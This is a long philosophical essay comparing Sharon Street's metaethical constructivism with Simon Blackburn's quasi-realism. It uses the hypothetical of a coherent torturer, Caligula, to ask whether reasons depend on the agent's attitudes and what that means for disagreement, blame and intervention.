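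Suppose Caligula recovers from a fever to find that he pities his victims, and everything else about him stays the same. On Street's view, he now has a reason to stop, and he didn't have one before. Blackburn thinks the victims' pain was a reason all along, and the fever has made Caligula start responding to it. Blackburn might add that Caligula's pity gives him a second reason, since torturing people will now distress him too, but that would be a small addition.

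Now suppose that Caligula stays the same and the magistrate changes. She used to agree with her clerk that the pain was a reason for Caligula to stop, but she has come to love torture herself. On Street's view, this doesn't change Caligula's reasons, because they never depended on her. It doesn't change them on Blackburn's view either. On his theory, her judgement was an attitude, so she stopped making the judgement when she lost the attitude. But we who are describing the case haven't changed. We still say that the pain is a reason for Caligula to stop, and that the magistrate has become a worse judge of such things.

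So on both views, a change in the judge doesn't change Caligula's reasons, though it may change what she thinks they are. If she assesses reasons as Street recommends, she can come to love torture and still give the same answers, because she is asking what the other person's outlook supports. If Blackburn is right about what judging is, she can't lose every attitude that favoured mercy and still judge that the pain is a reason for mercy.

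The two theories are easiest to confuse when Caligula considers his own case, because he is then both the agent and the judge. He concludes that he has no reason to stop. Street says that his attitudes make this conclusion true, while Blackburn says that they explain why he reaches it, and can add that the conclusion is false.

These explanations are compatible, since one is about what makes a judgement true and the other about what it is to make one. Dreier's explanation test compares only accounts of what it is to make a judgement, and on that question Street may be quite close to Blackburn. Berker reports that Street denies that normative judgements are beliefs, because they motivate people by their nature and beliefs don't. He thinks she would do better to call them an unusual kind of belief, because otherwise she has to say either that nobody ever knows what they have reason to do, or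 that people can know things without believing them. But even if Street and Blackburn agreed completely about what it is to judge that Caligula has a reason, they could still disagree about whether he has one.

### A world that enjoys cruelty

Blackburn also argues that Street's view has an unacceptable consequence of its own. He makes this argument in his reply to the 2011 article in which she extended the Darwinian Dilemma to quasi-realists.

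Street contrasts values with physical objects. We can explain why evolution made us good at noticing logs by the fact that creatures who trip over logs get hurt, and this explanation requires there to be logs. Her evolutionary explanation of why we value survival doesn't require survival to really be valuable, so it gives us no reason to think we are good at recognising value.

Blackburn accepts the contrast but thinks Street looks for support in the wrong place. He thinks that to find out whether evolution has led us towards moral truths, we have to take particular ones, such as that sympathy is good, and ask how creatures like us might have come to appreciate them. He therefore uses his values to assess where they came from. Street can't easily object to this in general, because she herself argues against Korsgaard that we can only judge values by other values. But she can still ask whether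 someone who reasons this way should call the results independent of his attitudes.

Blackburn then argues that Street's reasoning would leave every moral theorist with three bad options. They could deny that evolution and culture shaped our moral reactions, become complete moral sceptics, or say that a world in which we enjoyed cruelty to animals would be as good as this one and that there has been no moral progress since the days of bear-baiting. Street accepts the influence of evolution and rejects scepticism, so he thinks she is left with the third option, which he finds unacceptable.

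Street's texts suggest the reply that we compare the cruel world with ours from our own standpoints, which include a horror of cruelty. She equates valuing something with judging that one has reason to promote it, so she can say that we have excellent reason to prefer our world and to prevent the other. In that sense, she can call the cruel world worse and the end of bear-baiting progress. She may even be able to say that the crowds were making a mistake, since people who enjoyed a baiting but pitied an injured horse had values that could have given them reason to stay away.

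Suppose someone could put a drug in the water supply that would make us all love cruelty to animals and remove every value that conflicts with that love. On Street's view, we have strong reason to stop him, and if he succeeds the world will be worse by the standards we now hold. But a woman who drinks the water and comes to love dogfights has, on this view, no reason to avoid them. If the woman says the world has improved, she is right relative to her new standpoint. Blackburn can say that the woman is wrong, and that the dogs' pain is still a reason for her to avoid dogfights.

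Blackburn's charge therefore fails as he states it, because Street can call the cruel world worse. She can't, however, call its inhabitants mistaken if they are perfectly coherent. Greif, who objects that constructivism reduces to a form of individual relativism, would regard this as a serious problem. But it is the same verdict Street gives on Caligula, applied to a whole population, so someone who accepts it for one man has little new reason to reject it here.

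Hopster builds on Street's view to give constructivists a stronger notion of objectivity. He asks whether a moral judgement stays true across different standpoints, rather than whether it is true independently of all attitudes. If the condemnation of cruelty stayed true across all human standpoints, a constructivist could say that any human being who approved of cruelty was mistaken, even if everybody approved of it. This notion of objectivity wouldn't help with the people who drank the water if the drug really removed every value that might have counted against cruelty.

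Blackburn also argues from what Street says about error. Street allows that people can be wrong about their values when they haven't reflected enough, so she must accept that something might have been wrong even if we had thought otherwise. According to Blackburn, this is all that Ann and Ben agree on when they say that right and wrong don't depend on what we think. If accepting it leads to scepticism, then Street's view leads to scepticism too.

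Street can answer that Blackburn conflates two kinds of independence. The example of the traveller who overlooks the plane shows that a reason can be independent of what someone thinks about that reason, but the traveller's reason still depends on her judgement that she must get to Rome. Street objects to normative truths that are independent of all our evaluative attitudes taken together, and her account of error doesn't commit her to any.

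This answer protects Street's own theory, but it means she can't fault quasi-realists merely for saying that something would be wrong even if we thought it wasn't. She has to point to stronger claims, such as Blackburn's condemnation of kicking dogs even in a world where nobody has any value left that opposes it. Street can also use her present values to condemn that world, but she can't agree with Blackburn that its inhabitants would have a reason to stop.

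## Could either view adopt the other's verdict?

Street would have to change her theory to say that the people who drank the water have a reason to avoid dogfights, but Blackburn could agree with her that they have none without changing his. This is because they differ on whose standards decide whether a claim like "Caligula has a reason to stop" is true.

### Agent, speaker and assessor

At the trial of the vendetta killer, the magistrate's clerk says, "He had a reason to spare his victim." A century later, a historian whose family still admires vendettas reads this in the court records and thinks the clerk was wrong.

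An agent relativist would consult the killer's standards, because the clerk was talking about the killer. Nothing the killer cared about favoured mercy, so the clerk's remark was false and would have been false no matter who made it. A speaker relativist would consult the clerk's standards. These support mercy, so the clerk spoke truly, and the historian should admit this, even though she would also speak truly if she said the opposite. An assessor relativist would consult the standards of whoever is considering the remark, so it is true as assessed by the clerk and false as assessed by the historian.

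Street is an agent relativist. Sankaran quotes her statement that the standards for a person's reasons are "set by that person's set of judgments about her reasons". Her verdict on Caligula depends on using the agent's standards. If the speaker's or the assessor's standards applied instead, reasons would still depend on attitudes and there would still be no robust normative facts, but those of us who hate torture could truly say that Caligula has a reason to stop. So a philosopher can agree with Street that all reasons depend on someone's attitudes and still reject her verdict on Caligula.

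### Fred and Susan on lying

Assessor relativism can sound a lot like quasi-realism. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, uses this similarity to defend reductive realists, who think that normative properties exist but are descriptive properties. He starts with a version that looks very hard to defend, on which to call an act wrong is to say that it has the property of being something the user of the word "wrong" disapproves of. Suppose Fred disapproves of lying and says it is wrong, while Susan doesn't and says it isn't. It seems to follow that both are right.

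Robust realists will object that this result seems to rule out three things most of us believe. Quasi-realists have answered the same objection by naming, for each belief, an attitude they say it expresses.

| What most of us believe | The attitude a quasi-realist may pair with it |
|---|---|
| We can be mistaken about whether an act is wrong. | Approval of being willing to revise one's disapproval in response to new information |
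| If one person thinks an act is wrong and another thinks it is right, at least one of them is mistaken. | Disapproval of two people responding to the same facts with opposite attitudes to the same act |
| If we hadn't thought the act wrong, it would still have been wrong. | Disapproval of doing the act even in circumstances in which we don't disapprove of it |

A reductive realist can't say that these beliefs express attitudes, because she thinks normative judgements are beliefs that ascribe properties. But Streumer points out that she can use the same attitudes to pick out properties. For example, when Fred says that lying would still have been wrong if we hadn't thought so, he ascribes to lying the property of being such that Fred disapproves of it even in circumstances in which he doesn't mind it. If Fred has this attitude, lying has the property and what he says is true. Streumer calls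 someone who makes these moves a quasi-quasi-realist.

If "the user" of the word means the speaker, Fred and Susan still both seem to be right. Streumer therefore takes it to mean the person assessing whether the judgement is true. When Fred assesses the two judgements, he goes by his own disapproval of lying and finds his own judgement true and Susan's false. When Susan assesses them, she gets the opposite result. Only someone who both disapproves of lying and tolerates it would call both judgements true. A quasi-realist who accepts minimalism about truth gets the same pattern, because calling Susan's judgement true would express toleration of lying, and Fred doesn't tolerate it.

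Streumer defends the seemingly odd idea that a word could ascribe different properties depending on who assesses a sentence. The defense is that some phrases already depend on the audience. For example, "the property that the reader of this sentence is thinking about" picks out something different for each reader.

The quasi-quasi-realist also avoids some of the expressivist's work. She doesn't need minimalism to explain how moral judgements can be true, since on her view they are ordinary beliefs about properties. The expressivist also faces the Frege–Geach problem. Someone who says "If lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong" may not disapprove of lying at all, so the expressivist has to explain what "lying is wrong" means in that sentence. Streumer thinks the quasi-quasi-realist has much less of this problem to solve.

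### Does it matter which of them is right?

Streumer imagines two communities that are exactly alike except that expressivism is true of one and his form of reductive realism is true of the other. You live in one of them and want to find out which. You can't tell from your neighbours' attitudes or from the moral sentences they accept, because these are the same in both places. Members of both communities will say that lying is wrong because it undermines trust, not because people disapprove of it. Asking philosophers how moral words work won't settle it either, because they will disagree in both communities, as they do here.

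A difference in motivation looks more promising. In the expressivist community, someone who thinks lying is wrong disapproves of lying. In the other community, she believes that she disapproves of it, and a belief about one's attitudes may move a person less than the attitudes do. Streumer thinks the difference would probably be too small to detect, because plausible forms of expressivism allow that people's moral judgements sometimes don't move them.

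Streumer adds that robust realists will think both communities lack the same thing. In either community, no single person can correctly regard both Fred's judgement and Susan's as true. But a robust realist also wants it to be impossible for Fred's judgement to be true from his perspective while Susan's is true from hers. He concludes that perhaps the only thing that matters philosophically is whether moral truth depends on a perspective in this way, and that we could leave the choice between the two theories to linguists.

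The theories describe at least one case differently. A woman brought up to think gambling wicked still says that it is, and sincerely believes that she disapproves of it, but she enjoys the races, takes her children along and feels no guilt. On Streumer's version of reductive realism, she judges that gambling is wrong, and her judgement is false by her own standards. An expressivist would more naturally say that she no longer judges it to be wrong and is mistaken about her own mind. Streumer says that such mistakes would be highly unusual, which seems optimistic, since people often misjudge what they care about. Still, her neighbours would have no reason to treat her differently if they accepted one description rather than the other. The theories differ by Dreier's test because they give different accounts of what her judgement would consist in, but Streumer may be right that little else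 depends on the difference.

Streumer claims only that if quasi-realists' moves work for them, they work for reductive realists too. He acknowledges that a robust realist may instead conclude that the moves don't work for anybody, since they would make even a plainly relativist theory look respectable.

### What Street would have to give up

Streumer says in a note that Street is an agent relativist, and he sets such views aside. One reason his argument doesn't apply to her directly is that Fred and Susan's problem doesn't arise for her when people argue about a third person's reasons. Suppose Fred says that Caligula has a reason to stop and Susan says that he doesn't. On Street's view, Caligula's standpoint makes Susan right, whoever assesses the dispute. Street can also say that we might be mistaken about Caligula's reasons, and that they don't depend on what we think of them. Her difficulty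 is that they depend on his other evaluative judgments.

Street could try to copy Streumer's moves, using the agent's attitudes in place of the assessor's. The magistrate hates cruelty, and she also hates the idea of being cruel after she has stopped minding it. Street could say that this second attitude makes it true that the magistrate would still have a reason to spare prisoners even if she no longer cared about them. But suppose the magistrate drinks the water and loses every attitude opposed to cruelty. From her new standpoint, she has no reason to spare prisoners. Street would have to say both that the magistrate was right to think she would still have a reason and that she now doesn't have one. This version also wouldn't help with Caligula, who has never had an attitude like the magistrate's.

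To reach the verdict that Caligula has a reason to stop, Street would have to replace the agent's standpoint with the assessor's. His victims' pain would then be a reason for him to stop if the judgement that it is one withstood scrutiny from the assessor's standpoint, as it does from ours. Street could keep much of her theory, including her thin norms of valuing, her denial of robust normative facts and her view that we can only test values by other values. But from our standpoint, it would no longer be true that the ideally coherent anorexic has no reason to eat. Street would also lose her explanation of why the traveller's reason to board a plane is a reason *for her*, namely that it follows from the traveller's own judgement about getting to Rome. And whether Caligula has a reason to stop would depend on who was assessing the matter, since he would have one from our standpoint but not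 from his own.

Street would have to revise less of her view if she only wanted to say that torture would be wrong even if everybody liked it. She already distinguishes what morality requires from what an agent has reason to do. She could therefore say that what is wrong depends on the assessor's attitudes, while an agent's reasons depend on the agent's own attitudes. She would then agree with Blackburn that Caligula's acts would be wrong even in a world that approved of them, but still deny that he has any reason to avoid them.

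### What "ought" could mean for a constructivist

Blackburn might be able to accept Street's verdict without changing his mind about anything, depending on what she means by it. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, offer her a meaning for "ought". They start with Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street says that "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" follows from Ann's point of view. Schwartz and Velasco think this slightly misdescribes what follows. When Ann works out what to do, she thinks about grass and calculators, not about herself and her reasons, and she ends with an intention to buy a calculator.

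They therefore propose that "Ann ought to buy a calculator" is true if Ann's attitudes entail the intention to buy one. Ann plans to count blades of grass and believes she needs a calculator to do so. She buys a calculator in every possible situation in which her beliefs are true and she carries out her plans, so her attitudes entail buying one. They also sketch a looser version for ordinary cases, on which a person ought to do whatever ranks best by her values. The claim that someone has a reason to do something is weaker still. Someone who wants to get to Amarillo, far to the north, ought to drive, but he has some reason to start walking north, because walking makes him slightly more likely to arrive.

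The strict definition of "ought" doesn't handle Street's traveller. She doesn't know that only a plane will get her to Rome in time, so her beliefs leave open a situation in which she gets there in time by train. Schwartz and Velasco would have to add the relevant facts to her beliefs, which seems a natural repair.

Schwartz and Velasco use their definition to distinguish constructivists from expressivists. When an expressivist says that Caligula ought to torture someone, she takes a stand on his doing it. A constructivist who says the same thing only reports what his attitudes entail. If this is what Street means, Blackburn can accept her verdict and still condemn Caligula, just as the burglar's mother could accept everything the detective said. But Street would also have to give up a claim that Schwartz and Velasco quote, that constructivists agree with expressivists that normative terms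 express a state of mind "different from ordinary belief". A belief about what someone's attitudes entail seems to be an ordinary belief. On Schwartz and Velasco's account, Ann's intention to buy the calculator leads her to go to the shop, but a judgement about what she ought to do needn't move her.

Sankaran is more concerned with what determines the entailments. If Caligula's own judgements determined what follows from them, he could never be wrong about what follows. Sankaran proposes that the way an agent's community reasons determines what his judgements commit him to. This would allow other people to correct Caligula when he overlooks a consequence of what he values, but it wouldn't give him a value from which mercy follows.

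### Can Caligula be both wrong and accurate?

Barros wants to show that Street's verdict leaves room for genuine disagreement with Caligula. He denies that "right" changes its reference from speaker to speaker, as "today" does from day to day. If I say on Monday that today is sunny and you say on Tuesday that today isn't sunny, we haven't disagreed. Likewise, if "right" meant "right by my standards", Caligula could say that torture is right and the magistrate could say that it isn't, without contradicting each other. Barros reports that Street assumes a view of this kind in unpublished work, and he thinks it creates needless trouble for her.

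He prefers non-indexical contextualism, on which Caligula and the magistrate are considering the same claim, that torture is right. Caligula accepts it and the magistrate rejects it, so they disagree. But each judgement counts as correct or incorrect by the standards of the person making it, so they can both be correct in what philosophers call a faultless disagreement.

Paul Boghossian argues that the idea of faultless disagreement is incoherent. If the magistrate judges that torture isn't right, she must also judge that the claim "torture is right" is false. She must then think that anyone who believes torture is right is mistaken, so she can't regard Caligula as faultless. Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement*, reports that most theorists have come to reject faultless disagreement as incoherent.

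In one of his replies, Barros lets the magistrate call Caligula's judgement false but also "accurate", meaning true by the standards of the man who made it. This seems coherent. It also concedes very little to Caligula, and Blackburn could say the same thing, since he has never denied that Caligula's approval of torture fits Caligula's standards.

Barros presents non-indexical contextualism as a good match for constructivism, because on both views we judge an agent by the agent's own standards. The two views agree when Caligula talks about himself, since he is both the agent and the speaker. But Barros doesn't seem to notice that they can conflict when someone else talks about him. Suppose the magistrate is persuaded by her clerk and says that Caligula has a reason to stop. Her judgement is correct on the view Barros recommends, because her own standards support it, but false on Street's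 definition, because Caligula's standards don't. So if Street adopted Barros's semantics for claims about reasons, she would have to allow that someone who contradicts her about Caligula can be just as correct as he is.

### How Blackburn could agree with Street

Since expressivism leaves open what counts as a reason, an expressivist can reach Street's verdict. Suppose the magistrate has gone back to her original opinion and holds it in Gibbard's way, as a plan. She plans to do whatever best fits a given person's whole outlook if she is to be that person. Her plan is to board the plane if she is to be the traveller, and to go on torturing if she is to be Caligula. As herself, she plans to lock Caligula up. When she says that Caligula has no reason to stop, she expresses the part of her plan that is about being him.

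The magistrate now agrees with Street about Caligula, the anorexic and everyone else, but she holds that reasons depend on the agent's outlook in a way that Street can't. If someone asks whether they would still do so even if we all thought they didn't, the magistrate can say yes. She means that her plan covers situations in which she has stopped accepting it, as Blackburn's condemnation of kicking dogs does. If Street said the claim held whatever anyone's standpoint was, she would be accepting an independent normative truth.

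Blackburn would probably dislike the magistrate's plan, because it involves showing no mercy if one were Caligula. To share her opinion, he would have to change his attitudes but not his theory.

### Combining the two theories

Lenman (2012), in *Expressivism and Constructivism*, thinks that constructivists and expressivists need each other. He calls Street's view "attractive but unstable" because she doesn't say clearly what state of mind a judgement about reasons is. If it is a belief, he thinks she needs to say what the person believes. If it isn't, he thinks she might as well become an expressivist. Street denies that it is a belief, but she also distinguishes it from a desire, because anyone who judges that she has reason to pursue an end must also judge that she has reason to take the necessary means. Lenman replies that expressivists identify normative judgements with a special kind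 of desire, not with desires in general, and that a commitment to the means could be part of what makes this kind special.

He therefore rewrites Street's theory. For him, to think that a consideration is a reason for a person to act is to favour letting it guide deliberation and action in the service of certain concerns. Both the consideration and the concerns must be able to withstand scrutiny in the light of other reasons. This keeps Street's idea that we test our judgements about reasons against one another, as Neurath's sailors repair their ship, but it treats making such a judgement as a way of favouring something.

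On Lenman's account, if I judge that Caligula has a reason to torture, I favour his love of suffering guiding what he does. I don't favour that, however well it fits with the rest of his outlook. Someone could accept Lenman's account and still reach Street's verdict, but only if she favoured people's acting on whatever coherent aims they had. Anyone who accepts Street's definition is committed to her verdict, whereas on Lenman's account, as on Gibbard's, the verdict depends on the attitudes of the person judging.

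Lenman adds a separate account of moral reasons, on which to call something a moral reason is, roughly, to favour its guiding us because all of us, so far as we are reasonable, might agree to endorse it. He sees moral inquiry as a search for rules that people can live with together. When he says that torture is wrong, he means that he is deeply unwilling to accept any set of moral norms for his society that permits it, and anyone who wants to share a moral community with him has to deal with this. He likewise has to deal with what other people are unwilling to accept, provided they engage with him reasonably. He leaves open exactly who "we" are, but Caligula presumably doesn't meet the condition of reasonableness, so his objection needn't count against the rules that condemn him.

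Lenman presents this account of how to justify moral claims as part of ethics itself. He could instead have proposed that everyone defer to his superior wisdom, by force if necessary. He thinks there are extraordinarily good moral reasons to reject that proposal, but that nothing in expressivism counts against it. So he thinks expressivists, who can explain what it is to make a moral judgement, need constructivism to decide which judgements to make.

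### Is Caligula disagreeing with us at all?

So far, we have assumed that Caligula speaks our language. An alien evaluator might not, and it is less obvious that he would disagree with us about right and wrong, since he might be talking about something else.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised this problem in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It adapts Hilary Putnam's example of a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. The inhabitants call it "water". Most people think that their word refers to their liquid and ours to H2O, and that a visitor who noticed this would not disagree with them. Horgan and Timmons apply the idea to moral words, and Streumer has a case with the same structure. In Susan's community, an act's failure to maximise happiness causes people to call it wrong. In Fred's community,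 the cause is the act's violation of Kant's categorical imperative. If "wrong" refers to whatever regulates its use, as some realists think, then Susan and Fred are talking about different properties and may both be right. But when they argue about whether to tell a lie that would make everyone happier, they don't seem to be talking past each other in the way that people with different liquids would be.

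An expressivist would say that Fred and Susan disagree because they have opposing attitudes to the same lie. Both communities use "wrong" to condemn acts and to decide what to avoid. If Caligula also uses his word for "right" to endorse acts and to decide what to do, then he disagrees with us when he applies it to torture.

But some philosophers think that two words could play the same role and still stand for different properties. The puzzling case is a villain whose concept settles what he does and whom he criticises, just as "ought" does for us, but applies to very different acts. As a reviewer of Matti Eklund's 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts* explains, it isn't enough for the villain to have his own standards, because if they were only the rules of a horrible game he loved, we could criticise him for playing it. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*,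 writes the villain's concept as "ought*". We know that we ought to spare the prisoner, and the villain's community knows equally well that one ought* to torture him. If we say that people ought to be guided by what they ought to do, they can reply that people ought* to be guided by what they ought* to do. Asking which concept is better seems to require a concept from one side or the other.

Eklund thinks this is a problem for those he calls ardent realists, who want reality itself to favour some acts over others. More modest realists can accept that there are facts about what we ought to do and other facts about what we ought* to do, without looking for anything further. He considers whether expressivism could supply what the ardent realist wants, and concludes that it offers no solution that other views don't already offer.

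Neither Street nor Blackburn needs one. Street can let Caligula have our concept of a reason, because on her view his standpoint already makes different things reasons for him, and she never claimed that reality favoured ours. Blackburn can say that anyone who uses a concept to decide to torture people has an attitude that he opposes, whatever property the concept ascribes. *Against Schmought* (2021), a reply to Eklund, gives this way of thinking some support. It proposes that having and applying certain normative concepts involves attitudes that make it irrational to tolerate rival ones. If so, the magistrate can't sincerely judge that Caligula ought to stop while regarding "ought*" as an equally good guide. Caligula could presumably use the same argument against her. This would trouble an ardent realist more than it would Blackburn, who already expects Caligula to call his judgements false.

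A minimalist might hope to settle whether Caligula disagrees with us as quickly as she settles questions about truth. She could say that he and the magistrate disagree about whether torture is wrong if and only if one of them thinks it is wrong and the other thinks it isn't. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't help until we know whether "wrong" is the correct translation of Caligula's word. There may also be more than one kind of disagreement to look for. *Minimal Disagreement*, an article on words such as "tasty", notes that philosophers now accept many notions of disagreement. Barros mentions that people who seem to be arguing about an act are sometimes arguing about how to use a word, but he doubts that all our disagreements with Caligula are like this. An argument over usage also needs a conversation, whereas the magistrate could disagree with Caligula after reading about him.

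Suppose an interpreter at an alien court often hears acts of torture called "gar". If the aliens use the word only to classify acts that cause great pain, she should translate it as "agonising", and the magistrate will agree with what they say. If they also teach their children to do what is gar, praise those who do it, and stop deliberating once they have decided that an act is gar, then "right" is a better translation, and the magistrate will think that what they say is false. On Schwartz and Velasco's account of "ought", the aliens might also say that their king ought to torture the prisoner and mean only that this follows from what he values, in which case the magistrate could agree. But whatever the translation, the king still plans to torture the prisoner and the magistrate still wants to prevent it.

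## Does the difference change whether we blame, argue with or stop the agent?

The magistrate and her clerk agreed on the vendetta killer's sentence, although only the clerk thought the man had a reason to spare his victim. The clerk might still blame him where the magistrate thinks blame is out of place, or spend longer trying to persuade him. If they disagreed about Caligula in the same way, the magistrate's verdict would be Street's, and the clerk's would be one that Blackburn's theory allows.

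### Blaming someone who had no reason to stop

In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, Williams (1995) defends a condition on reasons that resembles Street's. A person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from his existing motivations could lead him to conclude that he should do it. These motivations include evaluations, attitudes and projects as well as desires. Philosophers call reasons that meet this condition internal. Williams thinks there are no external reasons, which would apply to a person whatever his motivations were. On this view, as on Street's, Caligula has no reason to stop.

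Williams noticed that this makes blame puzzling. In a passage that Gardner quotes in *Why Blame?*, Williams describes a man who neglects his wife and has no motivation to be concerned about her. We may think we can blame him, but if blaming him involves thinking that he had a reason to treat her better, that reason would have to be external, since nothing in him supplies an internal one. If there are no external reasons, blaming him seems somehow suspect.

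Gardner gives two answers. First, he assumes, without argument, that there are external reasons. Second, he says we can often blame people without appealing to external reasons. When we tell someone "You only have yourself to blame for missing the last train home", we are usually talking to a person who wanted to catch it. The second answer lets us keep much of our everyday blame, but it doesn't help with Caligula, because his cruelty doesn't frustrate any of his motivations.

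Williams kept the connection between blame and reasons but loosened it. Ng (2022) explains in *Blame Without Reasons* that Williams allowed blame to rest on "proleptic" reasons. The blamer treats a reason as if it already existed, and the blame may help to create it. Suppose the neglectful husband doesn't care about his wife but badly wants his brother to respect him. If his brother blames him for the neglect, he may start to treat her better to regain that respect, and in time may come to care about her.

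Bagley points out in *Properly Proleptic Blame* that there may have been no definite answer to how strong a reason his wife's happiness gave the husband to begin with. Sound deliberation from his present attitudes could lead him to any of several conclusions, which give her happiness different weights. In that case, his brother's blame could help to settle what the husband cares about.

Proleptic blame can't give Caligula a reason not to torture, because he doesn't want the respect of anyone who hates torture, and sound deliberation always leads him back to the same conclusion. So if blame requires a reason that he already had or one that blaming him might help to create, we can't properly blame him.

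Caligula would still be responsible for what he does. Gardner distinguishes responsibility from blameworthiness, because a person with a good excuse may be responsible for wrongdoing without being to blame for it. He also discusses Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently about the death than any spectator, even one beside him in the cab, and we would have doubts about him if he got over it too easily. Gardner takes this to show that the driver's responsibility matters even though he is not to blame. But it would be strange to say that Caligula is also responsible but not to blame. The driver would have done anything to avoid killing the child, while Caligula plans his victims' suffering and enjoys it. Anyone who thinks we can't blame either of them has to explain why the two cases seem so different.

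T. M. Scanlon's account of blame helps explain this. On his 2008 definition, which Michelle Mason quotes, we blame a person for an action when we take it to show something about him that impairs our relationship with him, and understand the relationship accordingly. The definition doesn't require the person to have had a reason to act differently. A rational being who is indifferent to morality can still show, by what he does, that he would hurt any of us if he felt like it. That seems to be enough for us to blame him on Scanlon's definition, whereas the driver has shown no such willingness to hurt people.

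Caligula's cruelty can impair the magistrate's relationship with him even if they are strangers. She has minimal dealings with other strangers, such as asking them for directions or sitting next to them on trains without expecting them to attack her, and she couldn't have even these with Caligula. If he lived on a planet that she could never visit, it would be less clear what his cruelty impaired, and she might only be able to disapprove of him.

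Disapproval of that kind may not amount to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon objected in 1986 to J. J. C. Smart's treatment of blame as a form of grading. Blame normally burdens the person blamed, often painfully, but a poor grade is not in itself a burden. Calling someone mistaken is also a kind of grading, as when a teacher marks a sum wrong without blaming the pupil. So Blackburn could call Caligula's judgements false without blaming him. If Street accepted something like Scanlon's definition of blame, she could blame Caligula without calling him mistaken.

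Street agrees with Williams that Caligula has no reason to stop, but her theory leaves open whether we can blame people only for ignoring reasons they had. If she accepts that limit on blame, she has to give up blaming Caligula, though she can go on hating what he does. Blackburn can also accept or reject the limit. If he shares the clerk's opinion that the prisoner's pain is a reason for Caligula to stop, he can blame Caligula either way. If he shares the magistrate's opinion that it isn't, he has the same choice as Street. So their verdicts on Caligula's reasons don't affect whether we may blame him unless blame requires that he had a reason to stop.

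Some of the things we say when we blame people do seem to require them. "What were you thinking?" suggests that the person would have acted better if he had thought properly, which isn't true of Caligula. But Gardner distinguishes blame from reproach, which is blame expressed to the person blamed. He thinks we should judge blame, like other attitudes, by whether it fits its object, whereas we can judge reproach by what it achieves. On this view, the clerk could think that Caligula fully deserves blame but that there is no point in telling him so.

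### Would it help to tell him that he is mistaken?

Suppose the clerk visits Caligula and tells him that he is mistaken, because he has a reason to stop. When Caligula asks what the reason is, the clerk says that the prisoner is in agony, which Caligula already knows and is enjoying. The clerk can describe the agony in more detail, but the magistrate could do the same without claiming that it gives Caligula a reason to stop.

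Blackburn scorns the idea that such a claim would make the difference. In *The Majesty of Reason*, Blackburn (2010) discusses philosophers who think that reasons exist whether or not anyone takes notice of them. He writes with irony that, if people who choose badly are choosing against reason, these philosophers hope to have found "a special lever with which to dislodge their vices". He counts himself, along with Hume and Williams, among the theorists accused of denying ethics its dignity.

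His irony seems justified in Caligula's case. We can sometimes change a person's mind by showing him that he is being unreasonable, but only if he minds being unreasonable, and usually only if we show it by standards he accepts. Caligula may mind very much about being unreasonable, but by his own standards he isn't.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill is more hopeful about external reasons. In *Ethics man and Kant countering counsels*, her review of the book containing Williams's article, she suspects that many people who believe in such reasons would call blame a minor matter and say that external reasons are mainly for guiding what we do next. They would admit that people's motivations often fall short of these reasons, but suggest that grasping one may sometimes "form, reform, even transform motivation".

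Sometimes a man who has never thought about where his meat comes from visits a slaughterhouse and gives up eating it. A realist may say that he grasped a reason that was there all along. Street and Blackburn would each describe the change differently, but anyone who wanted to persuade the man's brother would have reason to take him there too. Likewise, the magistrate and the clerk would both have reason to arrange for Caligula to visit the cells if that could transform him, but he already goes there every day and hasn't changed.

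The word "mistaken" might itself make a practical difference in one case. Caligula might want to do whatever he has most reason to do and trust the clerk to know what that is, just as people sometimes accept a doctor's advice to have a mole removed without understanding what is wrong with it. The clerk could then change his behaviour simply by telling him that he had a reason to stop. But Caligula would need grounds for this trust, and if he checked the clerk's record by his own standards, he would find that the clerk had been wrong about torture every time.

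Argument is more likely to work with real people, because we hardly ever know that someone's outlook contains nothing we could appeal to. The vendetta killer might love his fourteen-year-old nephew, whom the victim's family will probably kill next. The magistrate can ask him what he thinks will happen to the boy. On Street's view, the magistrate may be showing him a reason he already had to end the feud. The clerk thinks the man also has other reasons, including the lives of people he doesn't care about, but the clerk would be wise to start with the nephew too.

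The magistrate and the clerk might make different mistakes in such a conversation. The magistrate might decide too early that nothing the man cares about favours peace, and stop looking. The clerk might keep repeating a reason he thinks excellent long after it has obviously failed to move the man. Neither has to make the mistake, since the magistrate can keep looking, and the clerk can recognise that someone who has a reason may never respond to it.

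If the killer has nothing to lose by the feud, the magistrate can still order him to end it, call him cruel and warn him about prison. The clerk can sincerely tell him that he is overlooking a reason of his own, but the magistrate can do so only if she speaks as the husband's brother did, in the hope of making it true.

### Would his reasons ever make us let him carry on?

We don't need Caligula's agreement to stop him. Street thinks our own values give us reason to lock him up, and Blackburn can say the same. But someone who accepts that Caligula has most reason to torture might feel that this should count somewhat against stopping him. An example with invented numbers shows how much it would have to count to change her decision.

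Suppose we can measure everything we care about on a single scale. Stopping Caligula has a downside of 10 units, which includes the danger to the guards and whatever we think is bad about coercing anyone. If nobody stops him, he will do 100 units of harm. The clerk thinks Caligula has most reason to stop, and decides to intervene because 100 is more than 10.

The magistrate thinks that Caligula has most reason to carry on. Suppose she also thinks it is bad to thwart people who are doing what they have most reason to do, and so adds *w* to the badness of stopping him. She will still intervene as long as 10 + *w* is less than 100, so she will leave Caligula alone, and disagree with her clerk about what to do, only if *w* is more than 90. She would then have to think that going against Caligula's reasons was more than nine times as bad as everything else about stopping him, which hardly anyone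 who hates torture would think.

If the harm were only 12, *w* would have to exceed only 2. In general, when the harm outweighs the ordinary burden of preventing it, *w* must exceed the difference for the two of them to disagree about whether to intervene.

Ann, who values counting blades of grass above all else, could be a case of this second kind. She wants to spend a wet night counting, which will give her a bad cold. Her brother could keep her at home by hiding her boots. If he believes that she has most reason to go, even a little respect for people acting on their own reasons may persuade him not to hide them. If he believes that her health gives her a stronger reason to stay in, whatever she values, he may hide them. He might also think that people should be free to make their own mistakes, but that counts against stopping her whichever verdict he accepts.

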